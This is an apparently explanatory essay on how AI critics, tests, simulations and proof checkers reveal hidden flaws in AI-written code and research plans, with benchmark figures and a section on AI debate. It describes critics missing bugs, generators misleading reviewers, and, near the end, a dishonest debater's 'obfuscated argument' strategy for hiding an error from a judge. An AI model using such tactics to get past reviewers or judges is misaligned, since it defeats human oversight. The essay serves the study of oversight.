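# Critics, tests, simulations and machine-checked proofs that reveal hidden attributes of AI proposals

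## What a checking tool adds when a person chooses among AI proposals

AI systems draft computer code, plans, mathematical proofs and designs for experiments, and a person often decides which drafts to use. That person can base the decision only on what they notice. Several kinds of tool help them notice more before they commit to a draft: AI models that criticize it, automated tests that run it, simulations that predict its consequences, and programs that check a proof step by step. None of these tools covers everything that matters about a draft.

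Choosing among AI drafts is already an ordinary feature of programming products. OpenAI's *Command line options*, a reference page for its coding agent Codex, lists a setting that makes the agent attempt one task up to four times. OpenAI's announcement of the feature, reproduced in the forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, invited users to explore possible solutions and "pick the best approach".

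Suppose a developer asks for three versions of a change that makes an account page load faster. All three show the right page when the developer tries them. But with the third, if a customer closes the page at the wrong instant, the next customer whose request uses the same connection may receive the first customer's leftover data, including a name and address. The developer would almost certainly not encounter this fault in ten minutes of clicking through the page.

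ChatGPT had this kind of fault in March 2023, and OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains how it happened. OpenAI does not describe the code involved as AI-written. The company's server reused a pool of connections to a store of user data. A request went in at one end of a connection, a response came out at the other, and the connection returned to the pool. If something cancelled the request between those two steps, the response stayed behind, and the next unrelated request could pick it up. This usually produced an error, but occasionally the leftover data was the right type for the next request and looked valid. At 1 a.m. on March 20, a change to the server caused a spike in cancellations, and some users began to see other people's data.

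The AI system that produces the drafts is the *generator*, and each draft is a *proposal*. The *selector* is the person who accepts, rejects or picks among the proposals. The leak is a *hidden attribute*, a property that matters to the selector but that they cannot see by looking at the proposal. A *checking tool* is anything that reports on a proposal before the selector chooses, whether a critic (an AI model that writes comments pointing out flaws), a test suite, a simulator or a proof checker.

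A selector can choose only by attributes they perceive. If the three versions look alike to the developer, the choice is effectively random, and the developer picks the leaking version one time in three. Asking for ten versions would not help if leaks were equally common among them. However, a hidden attribute can correlate with a visible one. A developer who prefers short code will pick fewer leaking versions if leaks tend to come with long code, but more if the shortcut that keeps the code short also causes the leak. The developer cannot tell which of these is happening.

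Hidden flaws in working code can be very common. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six AI coding agents 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the software should do but never mentioned security. One hidden set of tests checked whether the code worked, and another replayed an attack against the running program. The agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the best agent passed both sets on only 25.1%. GPT-5.6-Sol passed the functional tests on 89.1% and both sets on 24.7%, so a developer who accepted all its working code would have accepted vulnerable code about 72% of the time. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reported an equivalent figure of around 80% for earlier agents. Both benchmarks use places where real software once had a vulnerability, so the rate across everyday code changes should be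 lower.

The agents did worst on scenarios that test whether code reveals data it should withhold. The benchmark has eight such scenarios, each in three sizes, so the six agents made 144 attempts. Only one attempt passed both sets of tests. When Wu and colleagues added a sentence requesting secure code to every task, three of the four agents they reran gained 15 to 21 percentage points overall, but scores on these scenarios stayed near the bottom. They attribute this to the specification never stating which data a response may reveal, which the right behaviour depends on.

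### Three kinds of quality

Economists have studied a similar problem in purchases and repairs. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated *search* qualities, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from *experience* qualities, which the buyer learns by using the product. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added *credence* qualities, which the buyer has trouble judging even after use. In their definition, quoted in *Contesting Fake News* (Rehsmann, Roussillon and Schweinzer, 2023), these qualities "cannot be evaluated in normal use" and take additional, costly information to assess. Their example was the removal of an appendix. The operation was right if the organ was diseased, but the patient can't tell whether it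 was from feeling well afterwards.

Car repair works the same way. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes a car that needed only an adjustment but got a new engine. The car runs, so the owner cannot tell that the new engine was unnecessary. More generally, customers can typically judge afterwards whether a service was enough to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary (Chiu and Karni, 2020, *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*).

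Whether a quality counts as search, experience or credence depends on circumstances as well as on the good. *Information Costs, Duration of Search and Turnover* (Wilde 1980) relates the line between search and experience qualities to the cost of inspection, among other things. The buyer's knowledge matters too. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a customer who can make the diagnosis may have no credence problem at all, and they cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. A checking tool can also change which kind a quality is, because it makes finding out easier and lets the selector learn before choosing what they would otherwise have learned in use or never.

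The ChatGPT leak had both experience and credence attributes. Some users experienced it directly when they saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. The exposure of payment details came to light only when OpenAI investigated further and found that the bug may have exposed them for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI thought earlier exposures were possible but had not confirmed any. Without the investigation, most of the people affected would have had no reason to suspect anything.

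Economists worried mainly about fraud, but an AI proposal can have a hidden flaw simply through error. The classification covers both cases because it depends on what the buyer can find out, not on why the seller fell short. Chiu and Karni name two ingredients of the credence problem in the 1973 analysis: the expert knows more than the customer, and having one party do both the diagnosis and the repair is cheaper. A coding agent that writes both a change and its tests is in the same position as a garage that diagnoses and repairs a car.

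Automated tests let a person learn about a proposal's experience qualities, which normally show up only in use, before choosing it. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. A simulation serves the same purpose for proposals whose real use would be slow, expensive or impossible to undo. For example, a city considering a new traffic plan can first run it on a model of its streets to learn about the jams it might cause.

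Proof checkers can help verify credence qualities, such as whether an account page never shows one customer's data to another, in whatever order requests arrive and fail. A proof can establish this for a mathematical description of the program, and a computer can check the proof. Testing can't establish it because there are more possible sequences of events than anyone could try. A year without complaints can't either, because a leak might have gone unnoticed or unreported.

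Critics are harder to classify because the selector can confirm some of their comments but not others. If a critic points to the line where the connection goes back into the pool too early, a competent developer can read the line and confirm the fault, which then becomes a search quality. But a selector without the right training can't confirm a comment that an experiment's control group differs subtly from the treated group. That comment is like a second mechanic's opinion. It may well be worth having, but its own quality is a credence quality.

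### What a clean report is worth

Checking tools miss some real flaws and raise *false alarms*, which are reports of flaws that do not exist. *Recall* is the share of real flaws that a tool reports, and *precision* is the share of reported flaws that are real. A tool gives a *clean report* when it finds nothing wrong. People choosing among proposals mostly act on clean reports, so it helps them to know how often a proposal with a clean report is flawed.

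If 300 of 1,000 proposals have one flaw each and the rest are sound, a tool with 70% recall flags 210 of the flawed proposals and misses 90. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the 700 sound proposals, it raises 70 false alarms, so it flags 280 proposals in total and its precision is 210 out of 280, or 75%. The tool passes the other 720, including the 90 flawed ones it missed. The chance that a randomly drawn proposal has a flaw is therefore 30% before the check and 12.5% (90 in 720) after a clean report.

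In general, write *p* for the share of proposals with a flaw, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of sound proposals that the tool wrongly flags. Then

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{clean report}) = \frac{(1-r)\,p}{(1-r)\,p + (1-f)(1-p)}$$

Odds make the effect easier to see. A clean report multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*), which for this tool is 0.3/0.9, or one third. The odds go from 3 to 7 down to 1 to 7. That factor belongs to the tool. Where the selector ends up also depends on where the generator started, as the same tool shows on three different batches of 1,000 proposals:

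| Flawed proposals | Flaws flagged | False alarms | Precision | Clean reports | Flawed, given a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 95 | 27% | 870 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 210 | 70 | 75% | 720 | 12.5% |
| 750 | 525 | 25 | 95% | 450 | 50% |

The share of flawed proposals in the bottom row is close to the share of GPT-5.6-Sol's working code that turned out vulnerable in the benchmark. At that rate, a proposal that gets a clean report from a fairly good tool is about as likely to be flawed as sound. In the top row, clean reports are very reliable, but nearly three flags in four are false, and a selector who sees that many false alarms may stop reading the flags. A tool's precision and recall figures therefore mean little without the share of flawed proposals in the batch used to measure them. False alarms also lead to the loss of good proposals. In the middle row, a selector who rejects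 everything with a flag rejects 70 sound proposals.

This arithmetic applies only to flaws that the tool examines. For a flaw outside its scope, recall is zero and the flaw doesn't affect whether the tool raises a flag, so the odds that the proposal has that flaw stay the same however many checks the tool runs.

Wu and colleagues trace a case similar to the developer's three versions. Three agents rebuilt the same Java file, which imports archives that users upload, and all three versions passed every functional test. Kimi-K3's version read the uploaded text with a standard library's default settings, which let an uploader make the program create an object of any type by naming that type in a tag. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's restricted reader instead. Kimi-K3's version passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests.

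The functional tests were good evidence that the import worked, but they did not help distinguish the three files by resistance to attack, because all three got the same clean report. Kimi-K3 had also tested its own work with a script that grew to 33 checks and led it to fix a problem with corrupt archives. The repairer's own diagnosis was diligent but missed the flaw. A security specialist who read the 207 lines might have spotted the unsafe call at once. For that reader, resistance to attack would have been a search quality, meaning one that can be judged by inspection.

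A tool that examines the right attribute can help a person choose a sound proposal only if there is one. On 252 of the 450 tasks, none of the six agents produced a version that passed both sets of tests, so even the best possible report could only have given the selector grounds to reject all six.

A critic's comments point out possible flaws, but the selector must judge whether each comment is right and what the critic may have missed. Passing tests show how a program behaved on the inputs someone chose, so the selector must decide whether those inputs include the situations that matter. A simulation predicts consequences, and the selector must judge how closely it matches reality and whether those consequences are wanted. A machine-checked proof establishes that a precise statement holds, but the selector must still work out whether that statement is the one they needed.

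## AI critics that point out bugs in code

Any recent chatbot will act as a critic if someone shows it a request and a proposed answer and asks what is wrong with the answer. A critic that comments freely finds more real bugs than one that reports only near-certain problems, but it also invents more. Much of the work of building a critic is managing this trade-off.

### Learning to criticize summaries

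Some of the early work was on summaries, not code. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) paid people to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and trained a language model to imitate them. These workers then critiqued the model's summaries, and the researchers trained the next model to write both summaries and critiques. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game. The model also learned to judge whether a summary has any flaw and whether a given critique is valid and helpful.

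The researchers then tested whether the critiques helped people. Labelers tried to find as many flaws as they could in summaries, either without critiques or with up to eight from the model. Nobody had a reliable list of the flaws in an ordinary summary, so some labelers wrote misleading summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and recorded what it was. People found the recorded flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. The average number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

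To check whether people with help simply copied down whatever the model suggested, the writers of the misleading summaries judged whether each criticism was valid. They judged 71% valid with help and 73% without it, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest. Even with help, people missed more than half of the deliberate flaws, in a task that takes a person about ten minutes.

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can put into words every flaw it can detect. To find out, they had the model write two summaries of the same thing and compared three ways of choosing between them:

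- **Generating:** take one at random.
- **Noticing:** take the one that the model's own yes-or-no judgement rates as less likely to be flawed.
- **Stating:** have the model write a critique of each, and have a person decide how severe each critique is, if it is valid at all. Take the summary with the less severe critique.

The model picked better summaries by judging whether they had flaws than by writing critiques of them, so it had information about quality that its critiques left out. This gap did not shrink in larger models. It also appeared in logic puzzles, but critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. The paper suggests that part of the gap on summaries may have an innocent explanation, because the model could recognize a labeler's writing style and guess that this labeler's work tends to have flaws, without knowing of any particular one. Either way, a verdict that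 something is wrong gives whoever is choosing between answers nothing to confirm unless it identifies the flaw.

### CriticGPT and planted bugs

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from a GPT-4 model. Saunders and colleagues had trained their model to imitate human critiques. CriticGPT learned from human ratings of model-written critiques, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The process had five steps:

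1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote, edits a subtle bug into it and describes the bug as a careful reviewer would. The contractor also runs an existing critic on the code, and is supposed to make the bug harder if the critic finds it in all three of three attempts.
2. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code: three from models and the contractor's own description. Each gets scores from 1 to 7 for whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contains trivial or invented problems, and how good it is overall.
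3. The researchers train a *reward model*, a second network that predicts the overall ratings.
4. They train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.
5. When the critic reviews new code, a search procedure generates many critiques and picks one.

Planting bugs gave the contractors who rated critiques something definite to check. When the code had no known bug, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

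The search procedure controls the trade-off between real and invented bugs. A critique consists of passages quoted from the code, each followed by a comment. The procedure forces the critic to start a new quotation, samples four ways of continuing, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest and repeats. After four rounds it has 28 critiques of various lengths, and it picks the one with the highest value of

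$$R + \lambda n$$

where *R* is the reward model's score, *n* is the number of quoted passages and *λ* is a bonus for each passage. Suppose a critique with two comments has a score of 1.0 and one with five comments has a score of 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. Raising the bonus therefore produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs and contain more false claims. An operator can change it without retraining anything.

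McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience in Python. The contractors could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. On planted bugs, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more than the contractors. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors writing shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They think some people could surely beat the models. CriticGPT also had an advantage on the planted bugs because it had trained on bugs of the same kind.

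In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Raters preferred the result to an unaided person's critique 60% of the time. These joint critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques by people alone. Contractors often deleted comments and seldom added any, so CriticGPT found most of the bugs and the contractors helped by removing invented ones.

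The researchers also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. In 24% of the cases where the critic reported a problem, a rater who saw the critique found that it justified a substantially lower rating. When a second rater looked at "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got similarly poor ratings. The two groups aren't quite comparable, because the critic had already picked out suspicious answers for the first, though picking them out is useful too.

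An early version of CriticGPT did worse in an experiment that closely resembled a selector's choice. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard competition problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to say which was which without running them. Its critiques made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computation, because they had sampled many solutions to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, while the critic got a single attempt at each. The main experiments were also limited to short pieces of code, and OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) notes that the work focused on errors a critic can point to in one place, whereas real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer.

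### A reviewer for everyday use

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic that OpenAI trained as part of Codex to review code. It comments on *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. It reviewed every pull request inside OpenAI and, as of October 2025, more than 100,000 a day from outside the company.

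Most earlier reviewing tools saw only the *diff*, the lines that a change adds or removes, and perhaps some code around them. This makes reviews quick, but a change can look right and still break another file that depends on it. OpenAI's reviewer can open any file in the repository and run code. With this access, a GPT-5 model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Adjusting CriticGPT's length bonus could improve one of these only by worsening the other. Running code also lets a critic test a suspicion before reporting it, which a critic of a research plan usually can't do.

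OpenAI put precision before recall because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. But when it uses critics to train code-writing models, it tries to catch as many mistakes as possible, because false alarms don't waste anybody's time. A training critic can also use extra information about what each task requires, while a reviewer of real code often has to infer what the developer wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one critic for both jobs, because a model trained to satisfy an over-sensitive critic may write overly cautious or stylized code that frustrates users.

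Their rule for which comments to show weighs the expected benefit of a comment against its expected cost. A good comment has a high value of

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose a real bug would cost the developer 60 minutes later on, checking the comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm does another 10 minutes of damage, for instance through an unnecessary change. If the comment has a 30% chance of being right, showing it gains 18 − 5 − 7 = 6 minutes on average. At 15% it loses 4.5 minutes. The comment breaks even when

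$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{C_{\text{checking}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}$$

which here is 15/70, or about 21%. The threshold changes a great deal with the type of problem:

| Problem | Minutes saved | Minutes to check | Minutes lost to a false alarm | Show if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 60 | 5 | 10 | 21% |
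| Bug that would cost a working day | 480 | 5 | 10 | 3% |
| Ordinary bug, slow to confirm | 60 | 30 | 10 | 57% |
| Ordinary bug, very slow to confirm | 60 | 60 | 10 | Never worth showing |
| Spelling mistake in a note | 4 | 5 | 10 | Never worth showing |

The fourth row is realistic. In a talk titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) describes spending an hour on a comment that had seemed wrong before discovering that it was right. Under this rule, the reviewer should mention a bug that is hard to confirm only if the stakes are high or the bug is nearly certain to be real. The reviewer therefore tends to leave out the flaws that are hardest for a person to see, which are the ones a selector most needs help with.

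A clean report can also leave out bugs that the reviewer suspected. If a reviewer holds back 100 comments that each have a 15% chance of being right, it will hold back 15 real bugs on average, and the developer will see none of them. That can still be right for an ordinary project, but software that controls a medical device needs a lower threshold for reporting, because a missed bug can do more harm. OpenAI lets teams adjust the balance between missed bugs and false alarms with written instructions stored in their repository.

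### What "acted on" shows

OpenAI reports that the reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. The author changes the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

If an author changes code after a comment, they thought the change was worth making, but the bug may not have been real. People accept harmless suggestions because that is quicker than arguing, and Codex often helps make the change, so accepting takes little effort. An ignored comment may also have been correct. The gap between 46% and 53% could mean that the reviewer is less accurate on AI-written code, or that people respond differently to comments on code they didn't write. Neither figure includes the bugs that the reviewer missed, such as any in the 64% of Codex's pull requests that it passed without comment.

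*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) is an independent study of why developers leave AI reviewers' comments open. It covers 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in public Python projects. Developers marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. This measure is looser than OpenAI's, because a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code.

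The researchers then read 470 discussions under comments that were still open. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment, usually by fixing the problem without closing the discussion. In 67 the comment was wrong, and in 112 the developer had written the code that way on purpose. Most open comments had no reply, so the developers' opinions of them are unknown. Convenience may also matter, since 75.5% of comments with a ready-made edit were useful by the study's measure, compared with 64.6% of the rest.

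We can learn even less about a reviewer from whether a project merges (accepts) a pull request. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects merged 45% of AI-written pull requests when only AI tools had commented, and 68% when only people had. But people may choose to comment on changes they already expect to merge. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of AI-written changes in popular projects had no recorded review, and AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments on AI-written changes in those projects.

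### How many bugs critics find

To measure recall, researchers need known bugs. They usually take a bug that somebody later fixed, trace it back to the pull request that introduced it, and ask a critic to review that pull request.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on known bugs in 174 pull requests. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. The judges counted sound suggestions about style or performance as useful, so a developer could be happy with the tool's comments even though it missed most of the bugs. An earlier test, *SWE-PRBench* (2026), compared eight models with human reviewers, and none found more than 31% of the problems the humans had flagged.

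Newer critics do much better. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, gave AI reviewers 1,000 pull requests from public projects, each with a bug that people had confirmed. The reviewers could explore the repository and run code, but did not know there was a bug to find. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 named the known bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. Among the Anthropic models compared, the best from five months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6, did so 47.7% of the time.

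Better models explain only part of the difference between a third and 72%. The same model, GPT-5-mini, found about 34% of the bugs in the first study and 44% in the second. Access to the repository may explain some of that increase, since Pereira and colleagues based their reviews on the diff, but the two studies also used different bugs.

Human reviewers caught about half of the bugs in Yang and colleagues' benchmark before the project merged the change, and missed the rest. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The researchers calculate that people and the critic together would catch 82.1%, which is all of the first half plus 64.2% of the second. This estimate comes from past reviews, not a trial in which people worked with the critic, and it assumes that people would review just as carefully if they had a critic. The human figure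 of 50% results from how the researchers chose the bugs, so it doesn't measure how good people are at reviewing. The benchmark also excludes bugs that nobody has noticed.

Across six leading models, the critic opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Sometimes the code's own description misled the critics. In one case, a note in the code and the text of the pull request both described the intended behavior, but the code didn't implement it, and every model approved the code. An AI generator that confidently describes its own faulty code could mislead a critic in the same way.

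Reviewers spent only about 8% of their turns running code. When Claude Opus 5 ran code, it found a few bugs that other models missed. In one review, it installed the tools needed to build the program and showed that a required file was missing from the finished product.

Tests on public projects may also overstate how well the critics perform. On 800 more pull requests from a large company's private code, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the public projects. This difference explained only a fifth of the drop. The paper suggests that private code also depends on specialist knowledge that was missing from the models' training data.

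The study also has evidence that critics leave out real bugs. Their standard instructions were to report only important findings. When the researchers asked for a comprehensive list instead, GPT-5.6-Sol went from about three comments per review to between four and five, and its top five comments included the known bug about 5 percentage points more often. Claude Opus 5 already wrote about six comments per review, and the new instructions barely changed its score. Yang and colleagues did not check whether the other comments were right, so they give no false-alarm rate alongside the 71.9%.

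### Cutting the budget

A company that reviews thousands of code changes a day has a reason to limit the computation each review uses. Trębacz and colleagues gave their reviewer less and less computation and tested it on bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. It still caught a large share of the serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. But as computation decreased, recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. OpenAI is watching this partly because the reviewer and the generator are the same underlying model. The test can't measure how well the reviewer catches bugs that the earlier one missed.

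*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured both missed bugs and false alarms. It used 90 AI-written changes to Django, a popular tool for building websites. All 90 passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. Claude Opus 5.5 could read the code and run its own tests before accepting or rejecting each change. It accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort, 47% at medium and 45% at high. At every setting, it rejected 2 of the 35 correct changes. Extra computation mostly reduced missed bugs here, whereas OpenAI had found that it mostly reduced false alarms.

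At low effort, Opus accepted 18 of the 90 changes without any recorded reasoning, and 6 of those acceptances were wrong. A selector who sees only the word "pass" can't tell these reviews from careful ones.

These acceptance rates may make the critic look worse than it is. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests checked. Without those 32, the sample is too small to show clearly that high effort beats low. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes a tool for this kind of review.

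Shen and colleagues estimate that about 17% of Django changes that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. If the rates are right, that share would fall by roughly half, to about 9%, among changes that Opus 5.5 also accepts at high effort, and to 12.5% among those it accepts at low effort.

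## AI critics of research plans and arguments that cannot be run

When a critic reports that a program crashes on an empty file, a developer can check by running the program on one. There is no such quick test for a comment that a planned experiment will measure the wrong thing. Running the experiment might settle the matter, but the review is meant to decide whether the experiment is worth running, so the selector has to judge the comment by reading it. Researchers measuring how good the critic is have the same difficulty, because they need to know which flaws are real.

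Experts can check arguments that cannot be run, but they often disagree. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five datasets of long written solutions in which experts marked the errors, in subjects including medicine, law, science and programming. For one dataset, two doctors read 2,383 sentences from AI-written arguments about surgery. Both objected to 598 of the sentences, and only one objected to another 479, which is 44% of the sentences that drew any objection.

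A critic may also give a wrong reason for a right verdict, such as a mistaken objection to a bad plan. The programming dataset has 648 solutions to coding problems, and testing could establish whether each one worked. Annotators read explanations in which GPT-4 argued for the correct verdict, and found problems with 323 of them.

Testing critics on planted flaws avoids some of this trouble, as it did with CriticGPT. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) has 713 test cases, made by having language models insert errors into machine-learning papers. Even when allowed to suggest ten passages, the best models of the time found the error in at most 39.1% of cases.

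### Choosing between two nearly identical plans

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) gives critics a much narrower task. Its benchmark has 1,858 pairs of plans for machine-learning experiments. One plan in each pair describes an experiment from a published paper, and the other is the same plan with a single planted flaw. The critic has to pick the sounder one.

The experiments came from 981 papers at three leading conferences. For each experiment, a language model listed the details in the paper, such as the data, the controls and the measurements, and marked anything missing as unspecified. Further model runs checked the list against the paper. A model then turned the list into a plan, typically about 1,050 words long. To introduce a flaw, a model chose one and edited the plan. The median edit changed 2% of the text, or about 20 words.

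A pair failed the automated checks if the edit matched another version of the experiment in the paper, made no difference to what an experimenter would do, introduced a flaw that nobody could spot without the paper, or revealed the flaw through odd wording. Each failing pair got one repair attempt and was discarded if it failed again. Finally, the researchers removed pairs that some models already solved easily.

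The most common flaw, in about a fifth of the pairs, is changing something else along with the thing being tested. A comparison of two training methods would have this flaw if one method also got newer data, because nobody could tell whether the method or the data caused the result. Other flaws include tuning one method more than the other and using a measurement that doesn't match the claim.

Each critic saw every pair twice, with the order of the plans swapped, and got credit only if it picked the sound plan both times. Random guessing scores 25% under this rule. A critic that always picks the first plan scores 0%, even though it is right half the time.

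Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered, but it declined to answer 7.8% of all pairs, and counting those as errors lowers its score to 73.5%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single comparisons, but it was right in both orders for only about 43% of pairs. Its pick changed with the order on 871 pairs, nearly half of the total.

Ebadian and colleagues had another model read Opus 4.6's reasoning on those 871 pairs, taken from the ordering in which it chose the sound plan. In 92% of them, the reasoning had identified the planted flaw and correctly explained why it mattered, so Opus 4.6 was usually doing more than picking the first option. Yet it chose the flawed plan when the order was reversed. Most models did better when the sound plan came first, and the researchers have no clear explanation for this.

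A selector can detect this instability only by asking the critic about each pair twice, once in each order. The figures imply that Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in both orders on about 53% of pairs, and that about 81% of those answers were right, compared with 66% of its answers overall. By the same calculation, more than 90% of Opus 5's consistent answers were right. A selector who discarded inconsistent answers would have fewer verdicts, but a larger share of them would be right.

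### Flaws that look like rigor

The researchers also read the reasoning in cases where models chose the flawed plan. Often the model had noticed the relevant issue and then excused it. One flawed plan used image captions that gave the method information it should not have had. The model noticed the leak but preferred this plan because it disclosed the leak, while the other plan left the procedure unspecified. Another model favored a flawed plan because it followed common practice in its field, and criticized the sound plan for being less standard.

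Models also repeated a flawed plan's own justification as if it were evidence, or misquoted the original paper from memory. Some contradicted themselves. For example, one flawed plan left failed cases out of its win rate. The same model called this a red flag when it read the plans in one order and a perfect solution when it read them in the other.

Detail, openness and familiar methods are usually good signs, and a person choosing among plans may well rely on them. But an AI can easily add all three to an unsound plan. A critic that rewards them mostly tells the person what they could already see.

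On 896 of the harder pairs, models did better when the researchers told them that one plan had a flaw and asked them to find it than when the researchers asked which plan was sounder. Naming the kind of flaw helped further, as did giving the models separate reviews of each plan with the criticisms sorted by severity. A selector can use part of this approach by asking a critic for the most serious defect in a plan. The experiment doesn't show how many false alarms that would cause, because every pair contained a flawed plan.

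### From the benchmark to a real plan

Removing the easy pairs lowers the scores, so Opus 5 would score higher than 77.9% on all the pairs the process produced. Using matched pairs raises the score compared with real review, because the critic can find the 20 words that differ between two nearly identical plans and consider only those. A real plan usually has no near-copy to compare it with, and it may have several weaknesses that interact.

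To get closer to that situation, Ebadian and colleagues had models score each plan alone from 0 to 100. Every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than in single comparisons. Opus 5 gave the sound plan the higher score in 68.8% of pairs, where chance is 50%. The researchers consider their results optimistic estimates of how reliable these models would be in real scientific oversight.

The answer key has errors too. Reviewers with graduate training in machine learning examined 210 pairs and judged that 166 had a real and consequential flaw. The sample deliberately included many hard pairs, and after adjusting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid. Of the reviewed pairs that three strong models had all failed, only 66% were valid. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable answers to invalid questions, which would make the scores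 too low.

When reviewers rejected a pair, they usually agreed that the edit changed the method but saw the change as a legitimate alternative or a trade-off. Some of these disputes can be settled only by running both experiments. The reviewers' results also can't be compared with the models' scores, because the reviewers saw the differences highlighted and knew that one plan had been tampered with.

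### Two models argue before a judge

If a selector can't confirm a critic's objection, it may help to see how well the objection stands up to a reply. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers to a question. The two systems respond to each other for a set number of rounds, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which is right.

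Researchers hope that exposing a flaw is easier than hiding one. Suppose a model defends a plan with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. Its opponent only has to point to that step. The judge can then check one step instead of 1,000, and the model gains little by including an error that its opponent is likely to find.

This fails if the opponent can't find the wrong step either. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. They illustrate it with a huge number known not to be prime, which a quick test can establish without finding the number's factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above X, so it must be prime. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without factoring the number, which is far too hard.

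Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, because a judge could learn to distrust it. But in debates they ran between people on physics questions, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with the same weakness. The debater starts from a false answer and picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. The debater argues from that claim, supports it with another chosen in the same way, and so on, until there is very likely an error somewhere but neither side knows where.

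Checking random steps of a long argument doesn't help much. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 20 has a 2% chance of finding it. An honest argument of the same length looks almost identical, since nearly every step the judge checks is correct in both. Rejecting all long arguments would mean rejecting many good ones.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a partial remedy. One debater still breaks the problem into smaller claims, but the other now estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to find the false one. This is a theoretical result about idealized debaters, and it doesn't show that people could follow such a debate.

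### Do judges become more accurate?

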